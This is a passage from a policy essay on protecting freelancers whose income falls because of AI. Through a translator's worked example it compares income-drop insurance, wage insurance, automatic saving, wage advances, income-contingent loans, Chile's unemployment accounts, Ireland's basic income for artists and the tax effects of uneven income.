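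The old returns showed what someone usually earned, but not what had happened since. The first two grants therefore relied on the claimant's word that the pandemic had harmed the business, so a plumber who had lost a tenth of their work could get as much as a wedding photographer who had lost all of it. Only the fifth and last grant, in 2021, depended on how far turnover had fallen. People whose turnover was down by at least 30 percent got the full 80 percent of their average profit, and others got 30 percent.

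Relying on past returns also left people out. People who became self-employed after April 2019 had no return for the tax office to use, so they had to wait until the fourth grant. The scheme also excluded people who earned more from a job than from self-employment, people who ran their business through a company and paid themselves dividends, and people with average profits above £50,000.

If Ana's first two years had been the last two tax years before the pandemic, and her figures were in pounds, her average profit would have been £50,000, the highest that qualified. She would have received £7,500. With slightly higher profits she would have received nothing, even if she had lost all her clients.

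The scheme paid about £28 billion to 2.9 million people over five grants. Like the American pandemic programme, it could accept weak evidence of loss because the cause was obvious.

### Speed or verification?

A freelancer who lost a client in January 2025 could not apply for ISCRO until 15 June 2026, because the test uses the whole of 2025. Before the scheme began, Acta, an association of Italian freelancers, criticised it on the grounds that the money would arrive too late to be useful and would reach very few people, according to Confprofessioni's press report.

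Italy already pays claims first and verifies income later. According to INPS's *Messaggio n. 1987* (2026), applicants certify their own income for the years in question, and a computer decides the claim. The computer repeats the calculation once the tax authority has final figures, and INPS recovers any overpayment. Checking therefore does not cause the delay, and Italy could pay much sooner if it measured income over a shorter period.

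A shorter period would change the amount as well as the date. Imagine a scheme that pays 60 percent of any shortfall below 70 percent of Ana's usual income, with no ceiling. Her usual income is 50,000 a year, so the threshold is 35,000 a year, 8,750 a quarter or about 2,917 a month. In year three she would receive:

| Income compared each | Total shortfall | Payment | Excess over the yearly calculation |
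|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 13,500 | 8,100 | 5,100 |
| Quarter | 6,750 | 4,050 | 1,050 |
| Year | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

The monthly version pays the most because it doesn't offset her bad months with her good ones. She receives benefit for February, when she earns nothing, despite earning 6,000 in January. It is also the easiest to manipulate. If she delayed her March invoice for 1,500 until April, she would receive 900 more in benefit without losing any income.

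An annual check could correct both problems, but Ana would then have to repay 5,100 of her 8,100 after a bad year, so most of the insurance would become a loan. With quarterly payments, she would repay only 1,050 and would wait up to three months for help, rather than until the following summer. For income as uneven as hers, quarterly payments with an annual check look like the better compromise, provided that freelancers report their income every quarter.

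Paying a share of the shortfall also removes ISCRO's sudden cut-off. If Ana earned 100 more, she would lose 60 in benefit instead of thousands. The scheme would still need an upper limit on payments to control its cost, but that would do less harm than ISCRO's ceiling on income, which excludes a freelancer whose income has fallen from 50,000 to 13,000.

None of these calculations shows whether Ana chose to have an empty September. ISCRO doesn't ask for proof that a fall in income was involuntary, and limits the cost of voluntary ones with low payments and the two-year wait. Under the monthly version above, if she turned down 3,000 of work to take a holiday, she would receive 1,750 and be only 1,250 worse off. Lowering the share from 60 to 40 percent would leave her about 1,830 worse off, but it would also cut her benefit by a third when she couldn't find work.

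An insurer could instead base the payment on the average fall in translators' incomes, which Ana cannot change by taking a month off. This would work well if AI reduced demand for all translators at once, but it would pay her nothing if her largest client closed while her colleagues stayed busy.

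## Does wage insurance help someone who leaves a job for contract work?

Ana decides when to send her invoices, but she cannot change the salary her last employer reported. Wage insurance uses that old salary to measure a loss. It pays people who lose a job and then take work that pays less:

yearly payment = share × (old pay − new pay)

Wage insurance often pays half the difference between a worker's old and new earnings. Someone who used to earn 50,000 and now earns 40,000 would get 5,000 a year. Payments stop after a fixed time, usually two years, or once they add up to a cap. People receive nothing until they are working again, so the scheme gives them a reason to take a job, whereas unemployment benefits stop when they do.

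### The American scheme for workers over 50

The United States had a scheme of this kind for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It began as a pilot in 2002 and became permanent in 2009. It was part of a larger programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which mainly offered retraining and up to three years of extended unemployment benefits. The whole programme ended in 2022.

After 2011, the main rules for wage insurance were:

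- The worker had to be at least 50 when starting the new job.
- The new job had to be at a different firm and pay less than the old one, but no more than $50,000 a year.
- The scheme paid up to half the gap for up to two years, to a total of $10,000.

The two years began when the worker found a job or ran out of ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever came first. Someone whose benefits ended after 26 weeks and who found work six months later had 18 months of cover left. More than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, and the average recipient got about $5,600.

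At least on paper, the scheme also covered people who became self-employed after a layoff, including those who moved to contract work. The formula compared hourly wages, so the state office had to estimate what a self-employed person earned per hour.

### Did it get people back to work?

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, provide the first good estimate of the scheme's effects. They linked layoffs at about 1,000 firms to Census Bureau records of quarterly pay, covering 76,500 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. They then compared workers on either side of the scheme's age limit of 50. When a plant closes, workers aged 49 and 51 lose their jobs for the same reason, but only the older group could get wage insurance. If employment jumped at exactly 50, the insurance would probably be the cause.

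The rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, and some people stop looking for work. To allow for this, the researchers also studied workers who faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance because their firms had applied for trade assistance and been turned down. Two years after the layoff, employment at age 50 jumped by 8.8 percentage points among workers whose firms had won approval and dropped by 7.7 points among the others. The difference, 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of being eligible for wage insurance.

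The effect ranged from 8 to 17 points over the first two years and had fallen almost to zero by the end of four years, because most of the uninsured workers had found jobs. But over those four years, the insured workers earned $18,260 more in wages, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. The estimated gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000 depending on which firms the researchers included.

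Several of their other results come with standard errors, from which one can work out a 95 percent range:

| | Just under 50 | Effect of eligibility | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months out of work after the layoff | 17.8 | −3.0 | −5.2 to −0.8 |
| Total months out of work over four years | 21.5 | −3.8 | −6.3 to −1.3 |
| Found any job within four years | 80% | +1 point | −5 to +6 points |
| Pay in first full quarter back at work | $7,929 | +$338 | −$894 to +$1,571 |
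| Changed industry within three years | 63% | −1 point | −9 to +7 points |

People returned to work about three months sooner, though the true figure could be between three weeks and five months. The insurance did not change whether they eventually found a job, nor did it lead them to move into new industries, which its early supporters had hoped it would do.

Insured workers did not accept lower pay, which is more surprising. The subsidy makes a job at 30,000 worth 40,000 to a worker who used to earn 50,000, so one would expect insured people to settle for less. The researchers attribute this result to the fact that job offers tend to worsen the longer people are out of work. Insured workers may have been less choosy, but they also searched while better jobs were still open to them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

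The size of the effect is less certain. Almost half of the 16.5 points comes from the fall in employment among workers at the rejected firms, so the estimate depends on disability rules affecting both groups equally. Evidence from age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change, supports this assumption. Employment among the approved workers fell at that age by about as much as it had among the rejected workers at 50. But in a standard model of job search, the insurance shortens time out of work by only six to eight weeks, about half the measured effect. That difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that the true effect may lie towards the lower end of the range.

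The study's pay records come from employers' filings for unemployment insurance, so a person who left a factory and went freelance would normally appear in them as out of work. The study therefore shows that wage insurance sped up the return to jobs with an employer, but not what happened to people who used the money to start contract work. If the insurance drew some people away from self-employment and into jobs, the study would count all of them as newly employed.

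### Did the scheme pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues conclude that the scheme paid for itself. They estimate that, for each eligible worker, the government gained $10,818 in extra tax and savings on unemployment benefits, and spent about $2,970 on insurance payments and $149 on administration. The payment figure is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone who knew about the scheme collected the average amount.

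Slightly more than half of the gain came from savings on unemployment benefits, which lasted unusually long for these workers. Under the usual 26-week limit, the government would save nothing on benefits when someone returned to work in month 15 instead of month 18. Even then, the remaining gain of more than $4,000 per worker would exceed the cost. The scheme also pays for itself if the estimate ignores the rejected firms and uses only the smaller jump among approved workers.

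The stronger reason for doubt is that the programme was small. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, and their employers usually didn't know about the payments. In a national scheme, an employer could offer 38,000 for a job that used to pay 40,000, knowing the government would cover half the difference. Insured workers might also get jobs that uninsured workers would otherwise have taken, in which case the government would gain less tax than the study implies.

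### Why did Canada and Germany find so little?

Canada tested a more generous version in 1995 and 1996. Its Earnings Supplement Project offered randomly chosen laid-off workers in five cities 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay, up to $250 a week for two years. Only about a fifth of them ever received a payment. According to *Wage insurance in an era of non-traditional work* (Holmberg and Wong, 2016), the offer raised full-time employment by 4.4 percent after six months, and half of that increase came from people who would otherwise have worked part-time. The evaluators judged the effect too small to justify the cost.

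The most likely explanation for the difference is that Canadians had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks of losing their old one. Most of those who got nothing had missed this deadline. In the American scheme, more than 40 percent of the eligible workers who went back to work took longer than 26 weeks. The American pilot had the same deadline before 2009, and few people used it then, although many also had not heard of it.

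A second Canadian experiment fits this explanation. The Self-Sufficiency Project gave welfare recipients a year to find full-time work and paid half the gap between their earnings and a fixed target. Hyman and colleagues report that its effects were very similar to those of the American scheme, and that it too paid for itself. This is only supporting evidence, because welfare recipients were in a different position from laid-off workers.

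Germany's scheme, for workers over 50, paid half the gap between old and new wages in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Researchers told a random group of unemployed people about it to see whether they would find work faster than others. Claims rose only slightly, perhaps because people had to apply before starting the new job, and the estimates were too imprecise to be very useful. Other German studies found minimal effects and noted that job centres did little to promote the scheme. The German evidence shows that a badly run scheme reaches few people, but we can learn little from it about how wage insurance affects those who receive it.

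The remaining evidence is one strong American study and one Canadian trial whose deadline excluded most people. Wage insurance looks promising for employees, provided they have enough time to find a job.

A deadline would harm contractors even more. A new freelancer might get one small project in the first six months and reach a full workload only after a year. Under the Canadian rules, which required at least 30 hours a week, that person might never have qualified.

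### What would Ana receive?

Ana resigned from her job, and wage insurance normally covers only people who lose one. Suppose instead that her employer laid her off and that she then earned exactly the same as a freelancer. A simple scheme that paid half the gap for two years would give her 6,000:

| | Contract income | Gap below 56,000 | Payment with a two-year limit | Payment with no time limit |
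|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 48,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Year two | 52,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Year three | 30,000 | 26,000 | 0 | 13,000 |
| Year four | 44,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Total | | | 6,000 | 25,000 |

The scheme pays her in her two best years and ends before her income collapses. If year three had come first, she would have received 13,000 for it, even though her need would have been the same.

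Low and colleagues found that employees' wage losses after a layoff usually shrink quickly, so a two-year limit makes sense for them. A contractor's income doesn't follow this pattern. Some freelancers start well because their old employer or its customers give them work, then struggle later when those contacts move on.

Ana would have received even less under the American rules. Her 52,000 in year two was above the $50,000 limit, so only year one would have counted. Payments also rose and fell with hours worked. This was reasonable for employees, since it stopped them from cutting their hours to collect more. But a contractor with no projects that month has no paid hours and no wage to top up, so Ana would have received nothing in those months unless the office counted the time she spent looking for clients.

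When a loss of income is lasting, wage insurance gives the worker time to adjust. Suppose the same employer laid off another translator on 56,000, who could earn only 32,000 at the new, lower rates. Insurance covering half the gap would pay 12,000 a year, or 24,000 over two years, although a $10,000 cap would cut that total by more than half. The money could help the translator retrain or find better clients, but in year three it would stop, leaving only the 32,000. Someone who was already freelancing when rates fell would get nothing, because no job had ended.

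### Insurance for the move, or for the life afterwards?

In a paper for the Aspen Institute, Holmberg and Wong considered whether wage insurance could be turned into permanent protection for contractors, which they called "income insurance". Whenever a contractor's yearly income fell below a baseline, the scheme would pay half the difference the following year. A contractor with a baseline of $45,000 who earned $35,000 would get $5,000.

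They found two problems and decided against it. The first is the choice of baseline. The worker's last salary would become less relevant each year. After Ana has freelanced for fifteen years, her old salary of 56,000 won't show what she could earn in a job or what she normally earns from clients. Using her average income over the past three to five years instead would turn the scheme into income-drop insurance, with the delays and gaps of Italy's ISCRO.

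The other problem is that the insurance may discourage people from taking more work. In Holmberg and Wong's example, the contractor who has earned $35,000 is offered another $10,000 of work near the end of the year, which would leave $7,500 after tax. Taking it would bring the year's income up to the baseline and cancel the $5,000 payment, so the contractor would be only $2,500 better off. Holmberg and Wong think many people would turn the work down.

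Employees with wage insurance face a similar loss of benefit when they earn more, but the American study found no sign that they took worse jobs. This may not hold for contractors, because an employee chooses among a few job offers and then works the hours the employer sets, while a contractor makes this choice with every project. If the insurance never ended, the contractor would keep making it for an entire career.

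Holmberg and Wong therefore recommend wage insurance only for people moving into contract work after losing a full-time job. This seems right. These workers have a previous salary to compare with their new earnings, an employer who can confirm the layoff, and a date on which payments will end. New freelancers also have the fewest clients in their first months, and are most likely to give up then for lack of cash. This insurance would not help with a bad year later, and Holmberg and Wong see it as one of several new protections that contractors would need.

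Even as help with the move to contract work, wage insurance could miss some workers affected by AI. The American scheme paid only for work at a different firm. If an agency laid off its translators and then hired them back as freelancers, they might not qualify, even though their employer had clearly moved them from jobs to projects.

If the scheme dropped that rule, the agency could replace Ana's salary of 56,000 with contracts worth 48,000, and the scheme would pay her 4,000 of the 8,000 difference. She would be more likely to accept, and the public would in effect help the agency cut her pay. A compromise would be to cover people whose former employer buys their work but charge that employer for part of the payments.

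### How could a contractor raise the payment?

Because the old salary is fixed, a contractor can raise the payment only by lowering the new income. Ana could do this by working less, but she could also delay income without losing any of it. If she waited until January to send 5,000 of invoices from the end of year two, her recorded income for year two would fall to 47,000 and her payment would rise from 2,000 to 4,500. The scheme would have ended by year three, so the extra income that year would not reduce any payment. If the scheme counted profit, buying a 3,000 computer in December instead of January would raise her payment by another 1,500.

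The American formula used hourly wages, so Ana's payment would have depended more on her hours and less on her invoices. Her old salary comes to about 26.90 an hour for a 40-hour week. In year one she earns 48,000. If she charges 40 an hour, she bills 1,200 hours. If only those hours count, she earns far more per hour than before and gets nothing. But freelancers also spend time finding clients, preparing quotes and chasing payments. If those tasks bring her total to 2,080 hours, she earns only about 23.10 an hour and would qualify for the full 4,000.

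Ana would gain by reporting more hours than she worked, whereas the usual worry with employees is that they will work too few. She would receive about 230 for the year if she reported 1,800 hours and 4,000 if she reported 2,080. Those extra five or six hours a week would be worth nearly 3,800 to her, and nobody else could check whether she had worked them.

The trade scheme's safeguards against manipulated pay worked only for employees. The scheme left overtime, bonuses and severance pay out of the old wage so that people could not inflate it just before a layoff. States also checked payslips against employers' records. Hyman and colleagues found no clustering of workers just below the $50,000 limit, which suggests that employees could not or did not manipulate their pay. This evidence does not show whether contractors, who have no payslips, would do the same.

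A fixed payment, rather than half the gap, would avoid most of these problems. A scheme could pay 250 a month for two years to anyone who was laid off and could show that they had started trading. Ana would get the same 6,000, and she would have no reason to delay an invoice or exaggerate her hours. But someone whose income fell by 30,000 would get no more than someone whose income fell by 3,000. American experiments with fixed bonuses for finding a job quickly had much smaller effects than wage insurance did, but the bonuses were only about a tenth as large.

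### Would a worker have to prove that AI was to blame?

Several new proposals include wage insurance as a response to AI. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) outlines an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would extend unemployment benefits and add retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. Marinescu sees it as the right tool if AI causes only a short rise in unemployment, but argues that support would have to shift towards a guaranteed income if jobs became permanently scarce, because there would be little point in encouraging people to look for work that did not exist. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, similarly called for wage insurance in a policy framework, as one of the measures for its less severe unemployment scenario, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*.

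If wage insurance is restricted to people displaced by AI, somebody has to decide who qualifies. The trade programme shows how this might work. A group of workers, their union or their firm petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether imports or a move abroad had caused the layoffs at their plant. If so, the programme covered everyone who lost a job there within a set period, without requiring each worker to prove their own case. It also covered workers at some of the plant's suppliers and customers.

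Investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still had to use a lot of judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, which often hit the same plant at the same time. They approved about 61 percent of petitions over the life of the programme. Earlier research by Hyman found that approval depended substantially on whether a lenient or a strict investigator happened to get the case.

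AI would be harder to identify than imports as the cause of a layoff, because imports are recorded at customs. Suppose a translation agency lays off ten people after losing its largest client to a cheaper rival. The agency may not know whether the rival charges less because it uses AI or because it pays its workers less. The agency might also misstate the cause, blaming AI to get its former staff a benefit or denying AI's role to avoid bad publicity.

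A staff translator who lost a job in that layoff and went freelance could at least join a group claim, but an existing freelancer could not, because there would be no plant or mass layoff to investigate. The scheme could get round this by certifying a whole occupation. If official figures showed that AI had sharply reduced demand for translation, every translator could qualify, with or without an employer. But the payments would also go to translators who had lost work for other reasons, and the scheme would still need to measure what freelancers used to earn.

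The alternative is to cover laid-off workers whatever the cause of the layoff. The Canadian trial did this. So did a plan President Obama proposed in 2016, which would have paid half the drop in pay to people who had spent at least three years in their last job and now earned less than $50,000. This would suit someone who moves from a job to contract work, since the layoff would be enough to qualify. It would also cost more. Holmberg and Wong cite estimates of between $3 billion and $20 billion a year for covering all displaced American workers, compared with $15 million for the trade pilot in 2006. One Republican congressman suggested paying for a wider scheme by cutting ordinary unemployment insurance, which is why some unions have opposed the idea.

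The economist Robert Litan has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, and in 2015 he said that a small addition to the federal unemployment tax on employers could pay for it. In autumn 2026 he published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, a costed strategy for protecting workers from AI's disruption of the labour market. A wage insurance scheme funded by the employers' tax could cover a laid-off worker who turns freelance, because the old employer would have paid in. It would leave out established freelancers unless their clients paid too. Holmberg and Wong suggest a federal tax on firms that hire contractors, which would raise the money, but the insurer would still have to work out what each contractor had lost.

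## Can savings, advances or a regular public payment smooth income?

A contractor who saves in good months doesn't need an insurer to work out what she has lost. Suppose Ana starts year three with 3,500 in savings and spends 2,500 every month:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
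| Savings at month's end | 7,000 | 4,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 |

Her savings of 3,500, equal to six weeks of spending, are enough to cover the four months when she earns nothing. They reach zero in June, but she never has to borrow or cut her spending, and by December she has saved the 3,500 again.

This works because 2,500 happens to be her average monthly income that year, which she can't know in January. If she kept spending what she earned in her first two years, 50,000 a year or about 4,170 a month, the 3,500 would run out in March. Keeping that up until December would use up 20,000 of savings. She would then need another 6,000 in year four, and in every later year that her income stayed at 44,000. A small buffer can even out her monthly income, but covering the bad year takes almost six times as much, and any buffer will eventually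 run out if the loss of income is permanent.

### Saving by default

Few people build up even small savings when they have to arrange it themselves. In *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings*, Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether employers could change this at a British care-home company and the Co-op, a retail group. They randomly divided new users of a pay app into three groups. The first group could sign up for the app's savings account on their own. The app asked the second group to choose whether to save. It enrolled the third group automatically, moving £40 from each monthly paycheck into the account unless they opted out. Everyone could withdraw the money at any time without a penalty.

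After a year, 62 percent of people enrolled automatically were using the account, compared with 19 percent of those who had to sign up. Asking people to choose barely raised participation. But automatic enrolment raised the average balance by only £113. If that whole increase belonged to the extra savers, they had about £260 each, or six to seven months of contributions. A low balance isn't necessarily a failure, since the money is meant for bad months. At a recycling company that began enrolling new staff automatically, their average balance after two years was £164 higher than that of staff hired earlier.

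An employer or government can also match what people save. The Co-op added 5 percent to employees' savings in all three groups of the trial, so the results don't show whether the match made a difference.

Ana has no paycheck, but her bank could move a fixed share of every client's payment into a savings account. (Some platforms pay into accounts for their workers.) At 3.5 percent, she would have saved her 3,500 by the end of year two. A fixed share suits her better than £40 a month because it takes nothing in months when she isn't paid. She might have to prove her identity to open the account, which can put people off. When the app began checking new savers' identities, the advantage of automatic enrolment over asking people to choose shrank to 26 percentage points after nine months.

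### Can people on low pay save enough?

In the British trials, automatic enrolment raised participation by similar amounts at different levels of pay. Nest Insight (2024), the research centre that convened the trials, also reports that opt-out rates don't appear to vary with income or financial resilience. These findings are some evidence against the common objection that low earners can't use savings to manage unstable income because they have nothing to spare.

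But that evidence also supports the objection. If people with no money to spare are as likely to stay enrolled as people with plenty, some of them are probably staying out of inertia. Nest Insight cites research in which extra debt partly offset people's new pension contributions. Someone who saves £40 but borrows £40 on a credit card is no better protected than before, and pays interest. Such borrowing is less likely with emergency savings, because people can withdraw the money when they run short.

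The amount workers would need to save is a bigger problem. Ganong and colleagues found that hourly workers' pay falls by more than 10 percent in about 15 percent of months, or roughly twice a year. They estimated that 57 percent of a loss carries over from each month to the next. At that rate, someone who usually earns 2,500 a month and loses 500 in one month would lose about 1,160 in total (500 ÷ (1 − 0.57)). Saving that much at 40 a month takes almost two and a half years. Months with extra hours would help, but many workers would have another bad month before they had saved enough.

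Low earners can't save much, as the objection says, but they can save a little. A balance of a few hundred pounds covers a car repair or a slow week, which may be enough to avoid an expensive loan.

### What early pay costs

Workers without savings can sometimes get their wages before payday through a service that providers call earned wage access. The app in the British trial let employees withdraw up to 40 percent of the pay they had earned so far that month, for a fee of £1.75 per withdrawal.

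An advance changes when pay arrives but doesn't increase it. A worker who is due 1,000 on Friday and takes 200 on Monday receives 800 on Friday, minus any fee. If 800 isn't enough for the next two weeks, the worker needs another advance.

Many people do use advances repeatedly. CFPB's *Data Spotlight*, from the US consumer finance regulator, covers eight firms that worked through employers in 2021 and 2022. Their average user took 27 advances a year, averaging $106 each, and paid about $69 in fees. Roughly a quarter of users took more than two a month. For a typical advance with a fee, the regulator calculated the annual interest rate as:

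(3.18 ÷ 106) × (365 ÷ 10) = 109.5 percent

Here the fee is $3.18 and payday is ten days away. Fees came to only about $2 for every $100 advanced, even though the rate sounds alarming. That can be a good deal for someone who would otherwise miss a bill. The yearly cost matters more, because it shows whether occasional use has become a regular deduction from pay.

Apps that lend directly to workers seem to be more expensive. *New data show apps multiply costs and financial insecurity for borrowers*, from the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against high-cost lending, reports that heavy users paid $421 in loan and overdraft fees in their first year. An earlier analysis by the Center found that 38 percent of users took 86 percent of the advances. Most users who already paid overdraft fees paid them more often after their first advance. This doesn't prove that the apps caused the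 increase, because people may turn to an app just as their finances get worse.

The regulator has withdrawn a 2024 proposal to treat all these advances as credit, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Earned Wage Access Products Are Not Loans*. Its new opinion exempts only advances that rely on verified payroll data and that the provider recovers through payroll. Ana is not on a payroll, so an advance to her would not be exempt. An advance on an unpaid invoice could still help her when a client pays late, but it would not have helped in September, when she had no work.

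### Borrowing against better years

A loan could cover a shortfall in September, but ordinary loans require the same repayment each month, however much the borrower earns. With an income-contingent loan, the borrower repays a share of later income. England and Australia lend to students this way.

Suppose Ana borrows 14,000 in year three to bring her income up to the 44,000 she will earn in year four. From then on she repays 5 percent of her income each year, without interest. She would pay 2,200 in year four and, if her income stayed the same, clear the debt in a little over six years. In another year like year three, she would pay only 1,500. If the lender wrote off any balance left after ten years, anyone who borrowed this amount and averaged less than 28,000 a year would never repay in full, so the write-off would act as a form of insurance against a lasting loss of income.

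These loans discourage work much less than income-drop insurance does. Ana would keep 95 of every extra 100 she earned, compared with 40 under insurance that replaced 60 percent of her shortfall. Adverse selection would remain a problem, because people who expect low incomes gain most from a loan that may be written off. Compulsory accounts with a right to overdraw would avoid this.

*Incentive Effects of Unemployment Insurance Savings Accounts* (Reyes, van Ours and Vodopivec, 2010) reviews the closest evidence, which comes from simulations of such accounts for employees. In a 1998 simulation by Feldstein and Altman, American workers put 4 percent of their wages into accounts that paid the usual unemployment benefits and could go below zero. The government forgave any debt at retirement. Only 5 to 7 percent of workers ended up in debt, and the cost to taxpayers fell by more than 60 percent.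 In a similar simulation for Slovenia, a quarter of workers ended up in debt even with modest benefits. Freelancers have gaps in work more often than employees lose jobs, so a larger share of them would probably end up in debt.

Private companies have also tried to smooth people's pay. An American app called Even, launched in the mid-2010s, worked out a user's average pay, held money back in good weeks and topped up bad ones. It later turned to budgeting tools and early access to wages, which it sold through employers. Such products probably stay small partly because the money is hard to collect. The CFPB found that firms recovering advances through payroll failed to collect about 0.3 percent of them, while a sample of firms lending directly to consumers lost more than 6 percent. A company that topped up Ana's income would have no payroll to collect from.

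### Chile's personal accounts

Chile has combined compulsory saving with a shared fund since 2002. ChileAtiende's *Seguro de Cesantía* (2026), an official guide, sets out the rules. Contributions come to 3 percent of pay:

| | Worker pays | Employer pays | Goes to the worker's account | Goes to the shared fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent contract | 0.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Fixed-term contract | 0 | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

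Workers can draw on their account whether they were laid off or resigned. They can take 70 percent of their recent average pay in the first month, 60 percent in the second and 45 percent in the third. The share falls to 30 percent by the sixth month and stays there until the money runs out. Workers keep anything left in the account at retirement.

The shared fund tops up payments to laid-off workers who have too little in their accounts. According to AFC (2024), which runs the system, these top-ups last up to five months, with two more when national unemployment is unusually high.

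Most workers need that fund if they are out of work for long. The first five withdrawals add up to two and a half months' pay, which takes nine and a half years to save at 2.2 percent of pay each month, ignoring investment returns.

The case for personal accounts is that people are more careful with their own money. Reyes and colleagues followed about 76,000 people who had lost permanent jobs. Those using the shared fund were slow to find work at first, then found it faster when their benefits were about to end, which suggests some had been waiting. People drawing on their own accounts showed no such pattern, and among them, those with more savings took no longer to find work than those with less.

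But people could choose whether to use the fund, and those who expected a long job search had more reason to. Reyes and colleagues found some sign that this distorted the results for women, but none for men. They also assumed that benefits lengthen unemployment only by weakening the incentive to search. But benefits can also give people without savings time to turn down an unsuitable job, which is one purpose of insurance.

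*Unemployment Insurance in Transition and Developing Countries* (2022) compares people just above and just below the 12 monthly contributions needed to use the fund, which avoids the bias that arises because people choose whether to use it. Eligibility delayed people's return to a covered job by only four or five days on average, but by 1.6 months for people new to the system. These estimates understate the effect on people who used the fund, because only about half of those eligible did.

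In the same study, only 7 percent of jobs that ended led to a claim. Among permanent workers, the best-paid fifth claimed after 23 percent of job endings and the worst-paid fifth after 5 percent. Many low-paid jobs end before the worker has contributed long enough to claim. *The Political Economy of Unemployment Insurance based on Individual Savings Accounts* (Sehnbruch, Carranza and Prieto, 2018) describes the system as compulsory saving with an insurance component. It traces the design to the distrust of shared risk in Chile in the 1980s and 1990s, when the country had recently moved its pensions into personal accounts.

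The system is solvent. Its income was about 1.5 times its spending in 2022–2026, down from 2.2 times in the 2010s, according to *Sala Cuna Universal y sostenibilidad del Seguro de Cesantía* (Villalobos Andueza, 2026). A bill would redirect 0.35 points of employers' contributions to childcare. Solvency is a poor measure of how well the accounts protect workers, because it is easier to achieve when so few people claim.

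Chile's scheme excludes the self-employed. Sehnbruch and colleagues point out that informal workers there rarely become unemployed, and instead earn less when times are bad. The same is true of Ana, so she would need an account that allows withdrawals in a bad month even if no job has ended. If she had saved 3 percent of her income in such an account in years one and two, she would have started year three with 3,000, close to the 3,500 she needed. But under Chile's withdrawal rates, she could take 70 percent of her usual income in February, about 2,900, which would leave almost nothing for May. With income as uneven as hers, the money would last longer if withdrawals only topped each month up to 2,500.

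### Ireland's weekly payment to artists

Ireland paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week from August 2022 to February 2026, whatever else they earned (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*). A lottery chose them from about 8,000 eligible applicants. About 1,000 others formed a comparison group and got a small fee for taking part. Because the choice was random, differences between the groups probably reflect the payment.

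After a year, recipients spent eight hours a week more on their art than the comparison group and fewer hours on other work, according to the Government of Ireland's *Arts Sector gathers to discuss Status of the Artist in Ireland*. They invested €550 a month more in their art and were more satisfied with their lives. These results show that the money changed the kind of work people did, but not that they worked more in total. A scheme for translators might have a different effect, since many artists already do other jobs to pay for their art.

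The pilot cost €105 million, but extra tax and lower welfare payments reduced the net cost to just under €72 million. Recipients therefore probably gained less than the full €325 a week. The Government of Ireland says society received €1.39 for every euro spent. Better mental health is a real benefit, but most of the €1.39 is an estimate of what it is worth in money. The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* (2025) puts the gain in wellbeing at almost €80 million and the value to audiences at €16.9 million. Without the wellbeing gain, the return would be roughly 30 cents per euro.

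If Ana's figures were in euros, the payment would add about 1,410 to her income each month. Her worst months in year three would bring in 1,410 instead of nothing, and her best month 7,410 instead of 6,000. The gap between them would still be 6,000. She would also still need 3,500 in savings to spend the same amount every month, because a fixed payment raises every month's income equally and so doesn't reduce the swings.

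A higher floor is still valuable because Ana could pay her rent in September and build up her savings much faster. The swings would also be smaller relative to her income, with the standard deviation falling from 85 to 54 percent of the average. She would have no reason to delay an invoice or turn down work to qualify. The drawback is the cost, since she would receive 16,900 a year even in year two, when she earned 52,000. BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025) describes a public consultation in which 97 percent of responses favoured making the scheme permanent, but nearly half of respondents wanted payments to depend on need.

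The government has since made the scheme permanent. It offers 2,000 people €325 a week for three years, after which another 2,000 will take their place. *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (Casey, 2026) reports a full-year budget of €34.4 million. More than 10,000 people applied, but Baker writes that the government had selected only 1,247 by early December 2026. According to *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026), appeals from rejected applicants are holding up the remaining places.

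The payment stops after three years, so an artist whose term ends during a bad year will lose €16,900 a year on top of any lost work. Creatives Unite's *The Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland* reports that some artists in the pilot were anxious about the payments ending.

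## Over what period should taxes and benefits count income?

A progressive tax charges higher rates on higher slices of income, and tax offices usually count each year's income separately. People whose income varies from year to year therefore pay more tax than people who earn the same total evenly.

Suppose the tax is 10 percent on the first 40,000 of yearly income and 30 percent on anything above that. Ana earns 174,000 over her four years, an average of 43,500. She pays 22,200 in tax, while a colleague who earns 43,500 every year pays 20,200. Ana pays 2,000 more because she earns only 30,000 in year three and leaves 10,000 of the 10 percent band unused. She can't carry the unused part over to her better years, so she pays 30 percent on 10,000 of income that would be taxed at 10 percent if she earned the same amount every year.

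The tax penalty on unstable income grows with the size of the swings. Schmalbeck's *Income Averaging After Twenty Years*, a 1984 law review article, calculates that an American couple with a taxable income of $40,000 in one year and nothing in the next paid almost 60 percent more in tax over the two years than a couple with $20,000 in each.

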